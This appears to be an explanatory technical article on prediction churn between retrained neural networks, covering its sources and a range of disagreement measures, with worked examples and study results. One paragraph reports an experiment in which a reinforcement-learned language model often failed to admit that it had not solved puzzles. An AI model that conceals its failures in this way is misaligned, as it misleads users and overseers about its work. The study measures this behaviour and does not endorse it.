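# Prediction churn between retrained neural networks

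## What prediction churn is and where it comes from

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two machine-learning models predict different labels. Two neural networks with the same architecture, training program, training examples and accuracy can still predict different labels for many inputs.

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same network design, ResNet-v2-50, five separate times on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Each copy classified about 76% of the test photographs correctly, but the copies gave different labels to some photographs. Even when all five labelled a photograph correctly, the probability they assigned to that label could vary considerably.

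A network with 76% accuracy misclassifies 24 of every 100 photographs. Two copies with that accuracy might make the same 24 errors or 24 entirely different ones, so they could agree on every photograph or disagree on 48 of every 100. The only way to find out how much they disagree is to compare their predictions one by one.

### Training a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". A neural network classifier computes a probability for each label from the numbers in the input and its own adjustable numbers, called weights. A network may have millions or billions of weights. It predicts the label with the highest probability. When there are only two labels, the probability of one of them, called the positive label (such as "the user will click"), is enough. The operator sets a decision threshold, often 0.5, and the prediction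 is positive if the probability is above the threshold and negative if it is below.

Churn depends partly on the threshold that turns a network's probability into a label. Suppose two networks put the chance that a borrower will default at 0.49 and 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, they give opposite labels despite their nearly identical estimates, while estimates of 0.55 and 0.95 would give the same label. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) includes a drawing of each network's threshold as a boundary through the space of possible inputs. Churn is the region between the two networks' boundaries, whereas accuracy counts only the inputs on the wrong side of one boundary. Close calls do not account for all churn, however. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the probabilities, as well as the labels, changed substantially from one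 copy to the next.

To train a network, engineers start with random weights and a set of labeled examples. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the true labels. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so it is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The program then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it a little that way. This process, called gradient descent, repeats batch after batch, usually for many full passes, or epochs, through the data set.

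A network can lower its loss without changing its accuracy, for example by raising the probability of the right label from 0.6 to 0.9. Engineers normally report both loss and accuracy on a test set not used in training.

With a convex loss, a linear model has a single bowl-shaped loss surface, so gradient descent reaches the same bottom wherever it starts. A neural network's loss surface has a great many low places of about equal depth, and gradient descent can end in different ones. This is why two networks can match on test performance while their predictions and mistakes differ widely, as Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) observed in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*.

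### The random choices in a training run

Which low place a network ends up in depends on random choices in the training recipe. Summers and Dinneen (2021) describe the main ones in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The program draws the initial weights at random. It also shuffles the examples, so the batches differ from run to run. It may use data augmentation, which randomly alters each example (flipping a photograph left to right, say) to stretch a limited data set. It may also use random operations inside the network. The best known is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step to discourage memorization. Engineers can, in principle, make all of these choices repeatable by reusing the same seed, the number from which a random-number generator starts.

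Training runs with the same seed can still differ in their arithmetic. Computers store most of these numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation, so the order of addition affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to store −99,999,999, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which engineers train most networks, split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the pieces in an order that can vary.

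The discrepancies are tiny. The outputs differed by 0.003% in one operation that Summers and Dinneen checked. But they also showed that a tiny change can lead to a different network. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of miniature photographs in ten classes, then trained it again with every random choice held fixed and a single weight changed by the smallest step the number format allows. After three epochs, one network had 41.27% accuracy and the other 30.85%. By the end of training they had reached 90.0% and 90.12%, but with different weights. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment over many runs, changing a different weight each time, the finished networks varied roughly as much as networks with entirely different initial weights.

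Neural networks can now be trained on GPUs with exactly repeatable results. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues eliminated churn on ordinary processors by fixing the initial weights and the data order. On GPUs, the weights of supposedly identical runs still drifted apart within 100 training steps, and the team called the hardware's contribution unavoidable. That was too strong even then, since Summers and Dinneen could switch off the randomness in the GPU library they used, which reduced speed by about 15%. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step and get the same result to the last bit. They distinguish determinism, where a computation repeats exactly on one machine, from reproducibility, where it also repeats exactly on different hardware. They achieved reproducibility across Nvidia and Apple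 GPUs and ordinary processors by imposing one order of addition and one set of rounding rules everywhere, which also reduced speed. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 also has a training system that is deterministic from end to end.

Exact replay is useful for auditing, but it doesn't eliminate churn. It guarantees that the same recipe yields the same network, whereas engineers usually retrain to get a different one. Anil and colleagues noted in 2018 that even with every nuisance factor controlled, a slight change to the input format or architecture would still lead to a different solution.

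An experiment by Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, supports them for current training methods. They trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions, and measured how often it admitted failure on puzzles it had not solved. Five repeats of one configuration matched bit for bit. Then they changed only how the program divided each batch into smaller pieces, which affects rounding but not the exact mathematics. Across six such configurations, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 33% to 46%, and the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. Rounding alone produced these differences, but the admission rate is a rate of behavior, not churn in the strict sense. It should also be expected to vary more than the answers, because the reward did not depend on it.

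### Three situations that share the name

Researchers use "churn" for the results of three different operations, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

The core case of prediction churn is disagreement between two networks trained on the same data with the same procedure. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (Bahri and Jiang, 2021) defines churn this way, comparing the networks on an identical test set. These differences are accidental, since no one has added data or deliberately changed the procedure, and they give a baseline for the other cases. Anil and colleagues reasoned that two versions of a model should differ at least as much as two reruns of one version. That seems right as long as engineers train the versions independently, but it can fail if they train the new version to imitate the old one.

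Retraining on a fresh sample, such as a laboratory's new batch of measurements of the same kind, adds another source of variation. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) studied this in chemistry in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. They imitated a fresh sample with the bootstrap, which draws examples at random from the existing training set, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the same size. Two such sets have about 40% of the original examples in common. Over nine data sets, the accuracy of two retrained classifiers differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules got a different label. Those were small networks with at most a few thousand training molecules, so the figures are weak evidence about large systems. Techniques that smooth out randomness in the weights, such as averaging several networks with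 different initial weights, did not reliably help. Their effect on the rate of flipped labels ranged from a 22.3% cut to a 12.5% increase, whereas methods that varied the data did reduce the rate.

Churn also occurs when a candidate model replaces the incumbent, the model now in service. The candidate usually has newer data, extra input features or a different design, and it is built to change some of the predictions. *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, says that ideally every change would be a "win", meaning a corrected error, and calls the additional wins and losses that cancel out "unnecessary churn". A loss, also called a negative flip, is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

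Chance also plays a large part in the churn that occurs when a model is updated. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) found that the test cases on which near-equally good models disagreed before an update often included most of those whose predicted labels changed after it. An operator can therefore get some warning of which predictions are likely to change by training several models on existing data.

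### Disagreement, churn and multiplicity

Separate lines of research developed their own terms for churn. In 2004, Madani, Pennock and Flake defined "disagreement" in *Co-Validation* as how often two independently trained classifiers differ on unlabelled data. They treated it as a convenient way to estimate error, not as a problem, and trained their two models on different halves of the training set. High disagreement shows that the learning method makes many errors, but low disagreement proves little, because a method that always gives the same answer never disagrees with itself.

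The term "churn" dates from 2016, when Cormier and colleagues used it for disagreement between successive versions of a model whose training examples or features had changed. Anil and colleagues extended it in 2018 to retraining after a "minor (or even no) change", and by 2021 both Bhojanapalli and colleagues and Bahri and Jiang were applying it to networks trained on identical data. Other papers use the terms predictive multiplicity or the Rashomon effect, which *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) treats as names for the same kind of disagreement. The emphasis differs slightly, since multiplicity concerns conflicts across a set of near-equally good models, while churn compares two.

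Churn causes practical problems for operators. Users get different results for no visible reason, and a new model that is more accurate on average may reject a loan applicant whom the old model would have approved. Software that depends on the model's output can break. Real improvements are also hard to detect among many changes that cancel out, and Bahri and Jiang note that teams need expensive live trials and human labelling wherever the candidate and incumbent models differ.

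### When disagreement is wanted

The same disagreement is useful in an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) showed why. For numerical predictions, the ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the average squared distance of their predictions from their mean. Suppose the true value is 5 and two networks predict 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their mean prediction is 6, and each prediction is 2 away from it, so the average squared distance is 4. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 5 − 4 = 1.

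People who work on ensembles now call disagreement among the member networks predictive diversity. It arises from the same randomness in training as churn, but the user sees only the average of the networks' predictions, which changes less between retrainings than a single network's prediction does.

More diversity is not always better, though. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers, many with an added loss term that pushed the members' predictions apart or together. Pushing them apart improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, the kind in practical use. Their explanation is that most predictions of a large network are already confident and correct, so pushing two of them apart makes at least one worse. In a further comparison of over 1,000 ensembles, mixing architectures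 helped much less than using stronger networks, even though the stronger networks disagreed less.

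## How disagreement between two models is measured

The simplest measure of disagreement is churn itself. For a test set of N inputs,

churn = (number of inputs to which the two models give different labels) ÷ N

The formula needs no true labels, so a team can compute churn on unlabelled data, but churn alone cannot show which model was right. For that, the team has to sort labelled inputs into four groups. Suppose an incumbent and a candidate each label the same 100 inputs as positive or negative, with these results:

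| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 86 | 4 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 5 | 5 |

The incumbent is right on 90 inputs and the candidate on 91. When there are only two labels, two wrong models must have given the same label, so these two disagree on 4 + 5 = 9 inputs and churn is 9%. The candidate's gain of one point comes from five wins and four negative flips. Every negative flip needs one win to cancel it, so for two labels

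churn = accuracy gain + 2 × negative flips

or 9 = 1 + 2 × 4. A team that knows the churn and the gain can therefore work out the negative flips without looking at a single case.

### The limits that accuracy sets

Accuracy restricts churn only loosely. Write e₁ and e₂ for the two error rates and w for the share of inputs that both models get wrong. With two labels, the models disagree exactly where one of them errs alone, so

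churn = (e₁ − w) + (e₂ − w) = e₁ + e₂ − 2w

The shared error rate w can range from zero to the smaller of the two models' error rates, so churn in the example lies between 10 + 9 − 2 × 9 = 1% and 10 + 9 = 19%. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the same pair of accuracies to show how wide this range is. At 1% churn, the candidate corrects one old error per 100 inputs and adds none, while at 19% it corrects all ten old errors and makes nine new ones. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10% × 9% = 0.9% of inputs and churn would be 17.2%, so the 9% churn in the example reflects considerable overlap.

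Both limits hold for any number of labels. The upper limit holds because, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out, two different labels cannot both be right, so at least one model is wrong whenever the two disagree. The lower limit holds because the models disagree on every input that only one of them gets right, and there must be at least enough of these inputs to account for the difference in accuracy.

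With a third label, two models can both get an input wrong and still disagree. If the five inputs that both models got wrong are photographs of dogs, one model may answer "cat" where the other answers "fox". Churn could then be anything from 9% to 14% with both accuracies unchanged, and the rule linking churn to negative flips gives only an upper limit. At 14% churn, that limit is 6.5 negative flips per 100 inputs, although there are still only four.

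When there are many labels, much of the churn can come from inputs that both models get wrong in different ways. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured churn of 15.2% between copies of a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. A second copy gave a different label to 5.9% of the photographs that the first got right and 44.8% of those it got wrong. The first copy was therefore right and the second wrong on about 4.5% of all photographs (5.9% of 76%). Since the copies are equally accurate, the reverse happened on about another 4.5%. On the remaining 6.3% of all photographs, about two-fifths of the churn, both copies were wrong in different ways. These disagreements don't affect accuracy, but they may matter to a user if one wrong answer is worse than another.

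### Negative flips and their denominators

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of how to update image classifiers without new mistakes, define the negative flip rate as a share of all inputs:

negative flip rate = (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ N

In the example, that rate is 4 ÷ 100 = 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the same name for a rate that divides by only the inputs the old model got right, which gives 4 ÷ 90 = 4.4%. The two rates are close when the old model is accurate and far apart when it is not. If an old model answers 25 of 100 hard questions correctly and its successor gets five of those 25 wrong, the first rate is 5% and the second is 20%.

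Under either definition, the rate tends to fall as the new model gets better, because every negative flip is one of the new model's errors. Yan and colleagues correct for this with a relative rate:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate ÷ ((1 − e_old) × e_new)

The relative rate is the observed rate divided by the rate that independent errors would produce. Here independent errors would produce a rate of 0.90 × 0.09 = 8.1%, so the relative rate is 4 ÷ 8.1, or 49%. Real pairs of models come out below 100% because both models learned from the same data.

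All of these rates ignore the samples that the new model corrects. A copy of the old model has no negative flips but also no improvement, so a negative flip rate means little without the model's accuracy. The rate is also easy to miscalculate from churn. Yan and colleagues report that two large networks, each 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, "differ on 10.4% of the samples", and halve that to get a negative flip rate of 5.2%. This is exact if the 10.4% covers only photographs that one network got right and the other got wrong. If it also covers photographs that both got wrong with different labels, 5.2% is too high.

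A chatbot's language model normally draws its words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The flip rate between two versions would then reflect this randomness as well as the change of version. Sheng and Lu avoid this by having each version always take the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), which gives one fixed answer per question.

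### When the positive label is rare

Churn divides by all inputs, and that hides disagreement when almost all of them are easy negatives. Suppose two fraud detectors each flag 1,000 of 100,000 payments and have 700 flagged payments in common. Each flags 300 that the other passes, so they disagree on 600 payments, and churn is 0.6%. But only 1,300 payments were flagged by at least one detector, and 600 of those, or 46%, are contested:

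contested share = (items flagged by exactly one model) ÷ (items flagged by at least one model)

Churn in this case could not have exceeded 2%, which would occur if the two detectors had no flagged payments in common. A detector that flagged nothing would have churn of only 1% against either of them. But after a switch from one detector to the other, the people who review flagged payments would see 30% of their list replaced by 300 new payments.

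The contested share does not measure whether the flags were correct. It also depends on the threshold, since a detector that flags more payments includes more borderline ones. It counts a disagreement only when the labels differ, so it misses smaller changes in probability, which can matter in the many systems that use the probability directly.

### Distances between probabilities

Bhojanapalli and colleagues defined surrogate churn to avoid the threshold's all-or-nothing effect. For each model, divide every label's probability by that model's largest probability, so that the top label scores 1. Then

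surrogate churn = ½ × the sum over labels of |score₁ − score₂|, averaged over inputs

The scores can also be raised to a power α before they are subtracted. A large α pushes every score below 1 toward zero and leaves only the top label, so the measure approaches ordinary churn. With α = 1, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as 0.04, and a change from 0.55 to 0.95 counts as 0.38.

On ImageNet, surrogate churn was 35%, against 15% for ordinary churn. Surrogate churn also depends on how confident the models are, so it can fall a lot even when the networks disagree on almost as many labels as before. In one experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the same team added a training penalty that pushed each network's probabilities toward the extremes. Surrogate churn fell from 71% to 55%, while the share of changed labels fell only from 27.0% to 26.8%.

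A second measure comes from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities p and q is the sum over labels of p × ln(p/q). It gives a different answer if p and q change places, so researchers often add the two directions:

symmetric KL = the sum over labels of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

KL divergence is mainly used in this field as a training penalty, because it changes smoothly with the network's weights and churn does not. It is harder to interpret as a measure of disagreement. *Anti-Distillation* (Shamir and Coviello, 2020), a Google paper on making ensembles more repeatable, explains that KL grows with the square of the gap between predictions when the gap is small, and that small probabilities inflate it. Summed over both directions, the KL for a gap of 0.004 is about 0.00006 if the predictions are 0.500 and 0.504, and about 0.00075, nearly twelve times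 as much, if they are 0.020 and 0.024. The sum is infinite if one model gives a label zero probability and the other does not.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, so it stays finite. Sheng and Lu compute it alongside KL for multiple-choice questions. But it is a poor way to identify wrong predictions. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) simulated ensembles and used this divergence among the members to choose 10% of cases for review. In all 40 settings, this caught fewer errors, by 13 to 65 percentage points, than choosing the cases where the ensemble's average probability was least certain. The score depends on both how close a case is to the threshold and how much the members' predictions vary, so a case can score high even when the average prediction is confident.

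Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that two models can give an input different labels only if the absolute differences between their probabilities, summed over all labels, exceed the smaller of the two models' confidences. Confidence here means the gap between a model's two highest probabilities. With two labels, if one model gives the first label a probability of 0.49 and the other gives it 0.51, each confidence is 0.02 and the total difference is 0.04, which is large enough for the predicted labels to differ. If both models give their top label a probability of at least 0.95, each confidence is at least 0.90, so a total difference of 0.10 cannot change the label.

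The table below applies the measures to four pairs of positive-label predictions, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Predictions | Label changes? | Surrogate churn | Symmetric KL | Relative PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | Yes | 0.039 | 0.0016 | 4% |
| 0.55 and 0.95 | No | 0.383 | 1.10 | 53% |
| 0.020 and 0.024 | No | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 18% |
| 0.976 and 0.980 | No | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 0.4% |

### Relative difference on the positive label

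The last column is the relative prediction difference, or PD. It suits systems such as online advertising, where the predicted probability of a click is usually a few percent. A prediction of 0.020 and one of 0.024 both mean "no click" at any sensible threshold, so no label changes. The probability still goes into an auction that decides which advertisement appears, and one model values the advertisement a fifth more highly than the other. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, define the measure for two models as

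relative PD = |p₁ − p₂| ÷ ((p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2), averaged over inputs

The difference between the two click predictions divided by their mean is 0.004 ÷ 0.022, or 18.2%. The largest possible value is 200%, when one of the models predicts zero.

Shamir and Coviello had earlier given a more general definition for any number of models. For each input, it averages the models' probabilities for each label, sums each model's distances from those averages across labels, and then averages the sums over models and inputs. With two models and two labels, this equals the absolute difference between their positive-label predictions, averaged over inputs. For example, if two models predict click probabilities of 0.020 and 0.024 for an input, each is 0.002 from the average on both the click and no-click labels, so their disagreement on that input is 0.004.

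They then offer several ways to turn this into a percentage, and the choice matters a great deal for rare positives:

- **Each label divided by its own average.** The result is 0.002 ÷ 0.022 + 0.002 ÷ 0.978 = 9.3%.
- **Both labels divided by the positive label's average.** The result is 0.004 ÷ 0.022 = 18.2%, the same as in Shamir and Lin's formula.
- **Only the label that actually occurred.** The result is 9.1% if the user clicked and 0.2% if not. If 2.2% of users click, it averages 0.4%.

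So the same two models can have a relative difference of 18%, 9% or 0.4%. The true-label version is the smallest because nearly all the true labels are "no click", and on those the models hardly differ in relative terms. When clicks occur as often as the average prediction implies, the true-label version exactly equals the plain gap of 0.004, so the division has no effect. This version also requires the outcome to be known. *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks* (Shamir, Lin and Coviello, 2020) repeats these definitions unchanged. Both papers use the positive-label version for Google's advertising data, and relative PD refers to that version from here on.

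Shamir and Coviello found that their results were much the same whichever measure they used. Their tables mostly support this, except in a comparison of ordinary ensembles of two, four and six networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As the ensembles grew, the plain difference between retrained ensembles fell from 0.078 to 0.061, but the relative difference on the true label rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, so whether larger ensembles were more stable depended on the measure.

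Relative PD also has weaknesses. It depends on which label counts as positive, as the last two rows of the table show. It gives heavy weight to differences between tiny predictions. For example, 0.0001 and 0.0002 differ by 67%, even if no one would ever show either item. It also does not distinguish a uniform shift from a change in ranking. If one model's click predictions were all 20% higher than the other's, relative PD would be 18% everywhere, but both models would rank the advertisements in the same order.

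### One input, many runs

Averages over a test set say nothing about a particular patient or loan applicant. For that, a team has to repeat the retraining run many times and look at the predictions for one input. If a share q of runs says "positive", two independent runs disagree when one says "positive" and the other "negative", which can happen in two orders:

flip rate = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

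An input's flip rate is zero when all runs agree on its label and peaks at 50% when they split evenly. The average flip rate over all inputs is the expected churn between two runs. A churn of 9% could therefore mean that runs split evenly on 18% of inputs, or that half of all inputs get their less common label in one run out of ten, with all runs agreeing on the remaining inputs in either case. Churn between one pair of models cannot distinguish these cases, although the difference would matter to the people affected by the predictions.

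Researchers scale the flip rate differently. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied training methods that add random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data, in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*. They double the rate to 4q(1 − q) so that it runs from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, 58% of retrained models correctly labeled a patient's tumor malignant and 42% labeled it benign. The chance that two of these models disagree is 49%, and the doubled figure is 97%.

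Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, use the undoubled version. They count the pairs of runs that fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold and divide by the total number of pairs. They describe this flip rate as running from 0 to 1, but with their 100 runs it cannot exceed 50.5%, so a value of 50% is almost the maximum. They also report the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks. If that range runs from 2% to 20% and no prediction reaches a 30% threshold, the flip rate is zero even though the range is 18 points wide.

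Another measure counts an input as unstable if any two models in a set disagree about it. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the share of such inputs ambiguity. It is a sensible worst-case measure, but it never falls as models are added to the set. An input that gets the unusual label in one run out of ten has an 18% chance of being ambiguous with two models, 65% with ten and over 99% with 50. An ambiguity figure therefore needs to be reported with the number of models compared.

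### Disagreement relative to error

People who build ensembles want to know whether the members disagree enough to be worth combining. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, argue that the raw disagreement rate is the wrong number for this and divide it by the members' average error rate:

disagreement-error ratio = average disagreement between members ÷ average error of members

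The ratio of classifiers' disagreement rate to their average error rate bounds the improvement from a majority vote, meaning the fraction of their average error that the vote removes. With two labels, the improvement is at most the ratio and at least the ratio minus one. If classifiers err on 30% of inputs and disagree on 15%, the ratio is 0.5, so voting removes at most half the errors. If they err on 2% and disagree on 3%, the ratio is 1.5, so voting removes at least half, even though they disagree far less often.

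The proof assumes that the ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that when the vote is close, the majority is right at least as often as it is wrong. Theisen and colleagues found that this held in all the image, text and tabular tasks they checked. The guarantee weakens as the number of labels grows. With ten labels, a ratio of 1.5 guarantees an improvement of only 10%, and a ratio of 1.44 or less guarantees none.

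In the example of 100 inputs, the ratio is 9 ÷ 9.5, or 0.95. The limits then allow any improvement from zero to 95%, a range too wide to be useful. The ratio is most informative when it is well below or well above 1, and it applies only to ensembles.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Two runs may be enough to measure average churn if the test set is large. Nine disagreements on 100 inputs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 16%, while 900 on 10,000 inputs narrow the range to between 8.4% and 9.6%. Measuring rare events takes even more inputs. On a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, Sheng and Lu found between 10 and 17 negative flips for each pair of model versions, and the difference between 10 and 17 could easily be chance.

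Measured disagreement usually depends little on which pair of models is compared. Across ten runs on ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a mean churn of 15.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points. Shamir and Lin likewise report that in Google's large recommendation systems, different pairs of copies of the same model have about the same PD, so one pair is usually enough. This saves a lot of money when a single training run covers billions of examples. But on Criteo, a public advertising dataset, Shamir and colleagues trained 40 copies of a standard network and found a relative PD of 36% with a standard deviation of 19 points. A single pair there could give a result far from the average, so it is safer to train at least a few extra copies of a new model before relying on one pair.

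PD estimates from different numbers of models are also not directly comparable, because the general definition of PD measures distance from the models' own average. The average of two models lies halfway between them, closer to each than the average of many models would be. If the predictions for an input follow a bell curve, the same spread produces a PD about 40% higher with 40 models than with two. Shamir and colleagues used 40 models on Criteo, 12 on MNIST and two on Google's own data, so their figures are not comparable across data sets without an adjustment.

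The disagreement rate used for ensembles is the chance that two randomly drawn members disagree. The same member can be drawn twice, and a model never disagrees with itself, so small ensembles have lower rates. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) shows that the rate among N models is about (N − 1)/N of its value for a very large ensemble. With three models it is two-thirds, so the paper multiplies the rate by 1.5 to estimate the large-ensemble value, and uses this to predict the error of much larger ensembles. Kulynych and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to a single input, multiplying 4q(1 − q) by m/(m − 1) when they estimate q from m runs. Miller and Blume count only pairs of distinct runs, so they don't need a correction.

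Reliably estimating the flip rate for an individual input takes many more retrainings. Kulynych and colleagues use a measure equal to twice the flip rate, and proved that 5,000 retrainings keep its error to at most 0.08 with 95% probability. With 100 retrainings, their formula guarantees only an error below 0.63, which is close to no guarantee. But the formula covers the worst case, and ordinary sampling theory suggests a typical margin of no more than about 0.2 for 100 retrainings, or 0.1 on the flip rate itself. That is precise enough to distinguish a patient whose prediction is stable from one whose prediction is close to random, but not to rank two patients whose predictions are both somewhat unstable.

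Adding more inputs takes little extra computation, since the same retrained models can score all of them. With 5,000 runs, the formula gives an error bound of 0.08 for a single input and 0.15 for 10,000 inputs at once. But 5,000 runs are practical only for small models. Kulynych and colleagues trained that many for their tables of patients and credit applicants, but only 50 for their image classifier, because more would have taken too much computation.

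## Image classifiers retrained from one recipe

Researchers usually measure churn on collections of labeled photographs, because they can retrain the same network many times and check every prediction. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten copies of a network on each of five collections. The copies differed in their initial weights, batch orders, and random crops and flips of the training photographs. The team had already tuned the other settings for accuracy. Besides CIFAR-10, ImageNet and iNaturalist, they used CIFAR-100, a set of miniature photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from Google Street View.

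| Collection | Accuracy | Churn | Churn where the first copy was right | Churn where the first copy was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% |

Accuracy hardly varied between copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, but the labels varied a great deal. Of every 100 CIFAR-100 photographs, the first copy labelled about 73 correctly. The second copy mislabelled about 8 of those and correctly labelled about 8 that the first copy had got wrong. On another 10, both copies were wrong but gave different labels.

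When a network is retrained, its wrong answers are much more likely to change than its right ones. But an accurate network has few wrong answers, so on CIFAR-10 the photographs that the first copy got right still account for 2.5 of the 5.7 percentage points of churn.

Accuracy does not predict churn well across collections. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks are within three points of each other in accuracy, yet churn is nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100. Churn almost equals the error rate on the two CIFAR collections, a pattern that *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes for independently trained networks, but is far below it on ImageNet.

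### Which random choices matter

To find the causes of churn, Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained a smaller network on CIFAR-10, five times under each condition. On CPUs, churn was 8.0% with nothing fixed and 5.7% when all copies started from the same initial weights. It was 7.9% when the copies instead trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same crops and flips, and zero when both the weights and the data were fixed. On GPUs, churn was 5.9% with the same initial weights, 7.7% with the same data, and 3.7% with both.

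The reductions in churn are not additive. Fixing the initial weights alone removed 2.2 points and fixing the data order alone removed 0.1, but fixing both removed all 8.0. A single remaining source of randomness, such as the rounding differences on GPUs, is enough to make the copies reach different solutions.

Summers and Dinneen ran a larger version of this test, also on CIFAR-10, and got a different result for the initial weights. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 copies, varying that source and fixing everything else. Churn was 10.7% when they varied only the initial weights, 10.6% for the data order, 10.7% for the crops and flips, and 10.5% for the GPU's rounding. Varying all of them at once also gave 10.7%, and the tiny change to a single initial weight, described earlier, gave 10.6%. These figures suggest that giving every copy the same initial weights would not reduce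 churn.

The instability comes from the network's layers. When Summers and Dinneen made the same tiny change to a linear model, none of its test predictions changed, but when they added one hidden layer, the predictions varied again.

A third experiment agrees with theirs. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the deliberate randomness in a training recipe with rounding noise from the hardware and software. When they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the deliberate randomness alone gave 14.9% churn, the rounding noise alone gave 14.7%, and the two together gave about the same or slightly more. They concluded that a team should control randomness at every level or not at all.

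Rounding noise had as large an effect as a full change of seed in two of the three experiments, and less than half as large an effect in the other. Differences between the recipes probably explain this, though none of the teams tested it. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that a tiny disturbance reliably drives two runs apart during an early chaotic phase of training, and that the effect then fades rapidly. A recipe with a short chaotic phase would give a rounding difference less time to grow.

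The length of that phase seems to vary, too. Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for only the first 50 of 500 epochs, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* reports a related pattern in small networks trained to distinguish two kinds of photograph. After two epochs, networks that differed only in their initial weights had more similar distributions of confidence than networks that differed only in their batches. After 50 epochs, this difference had largely disappeared.

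### Noise from hardware and software

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained one network 16 times on CIFAR-100 with identical seeds, libraries and GPU. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. They trace the variation to three habits of the software:

- Several processes load the training data in parallel and may finish in a different order each time.
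- The GPU library times several algorithms for each operation at the start of a run and keeps the fastest, which may not be the same one next time.
- Parallel threads add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding as described earlier.

Accuracy on single classes varied far more, and on camels it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5% across the 16 networks. Those figures match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the camel class was probably small and a few photographs could change its score a lot. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by the same team, 84% were unaware or unsure that software alone could cause such differences.

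Zhuang and colleagues repeated their comparison on several chips. Among the GPUs, the V100 produced the most churn from rounding noise, possibly because it had the most parallel cores. Google's TPU, which carries out its operations in a fixed sequence, produced none when the data arrived in the same order, but changing the order brought the noise back. When the team put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch, changing their order made no mathematical difference, but the networks still diverged because the chip added the same numbers in a different sequence.

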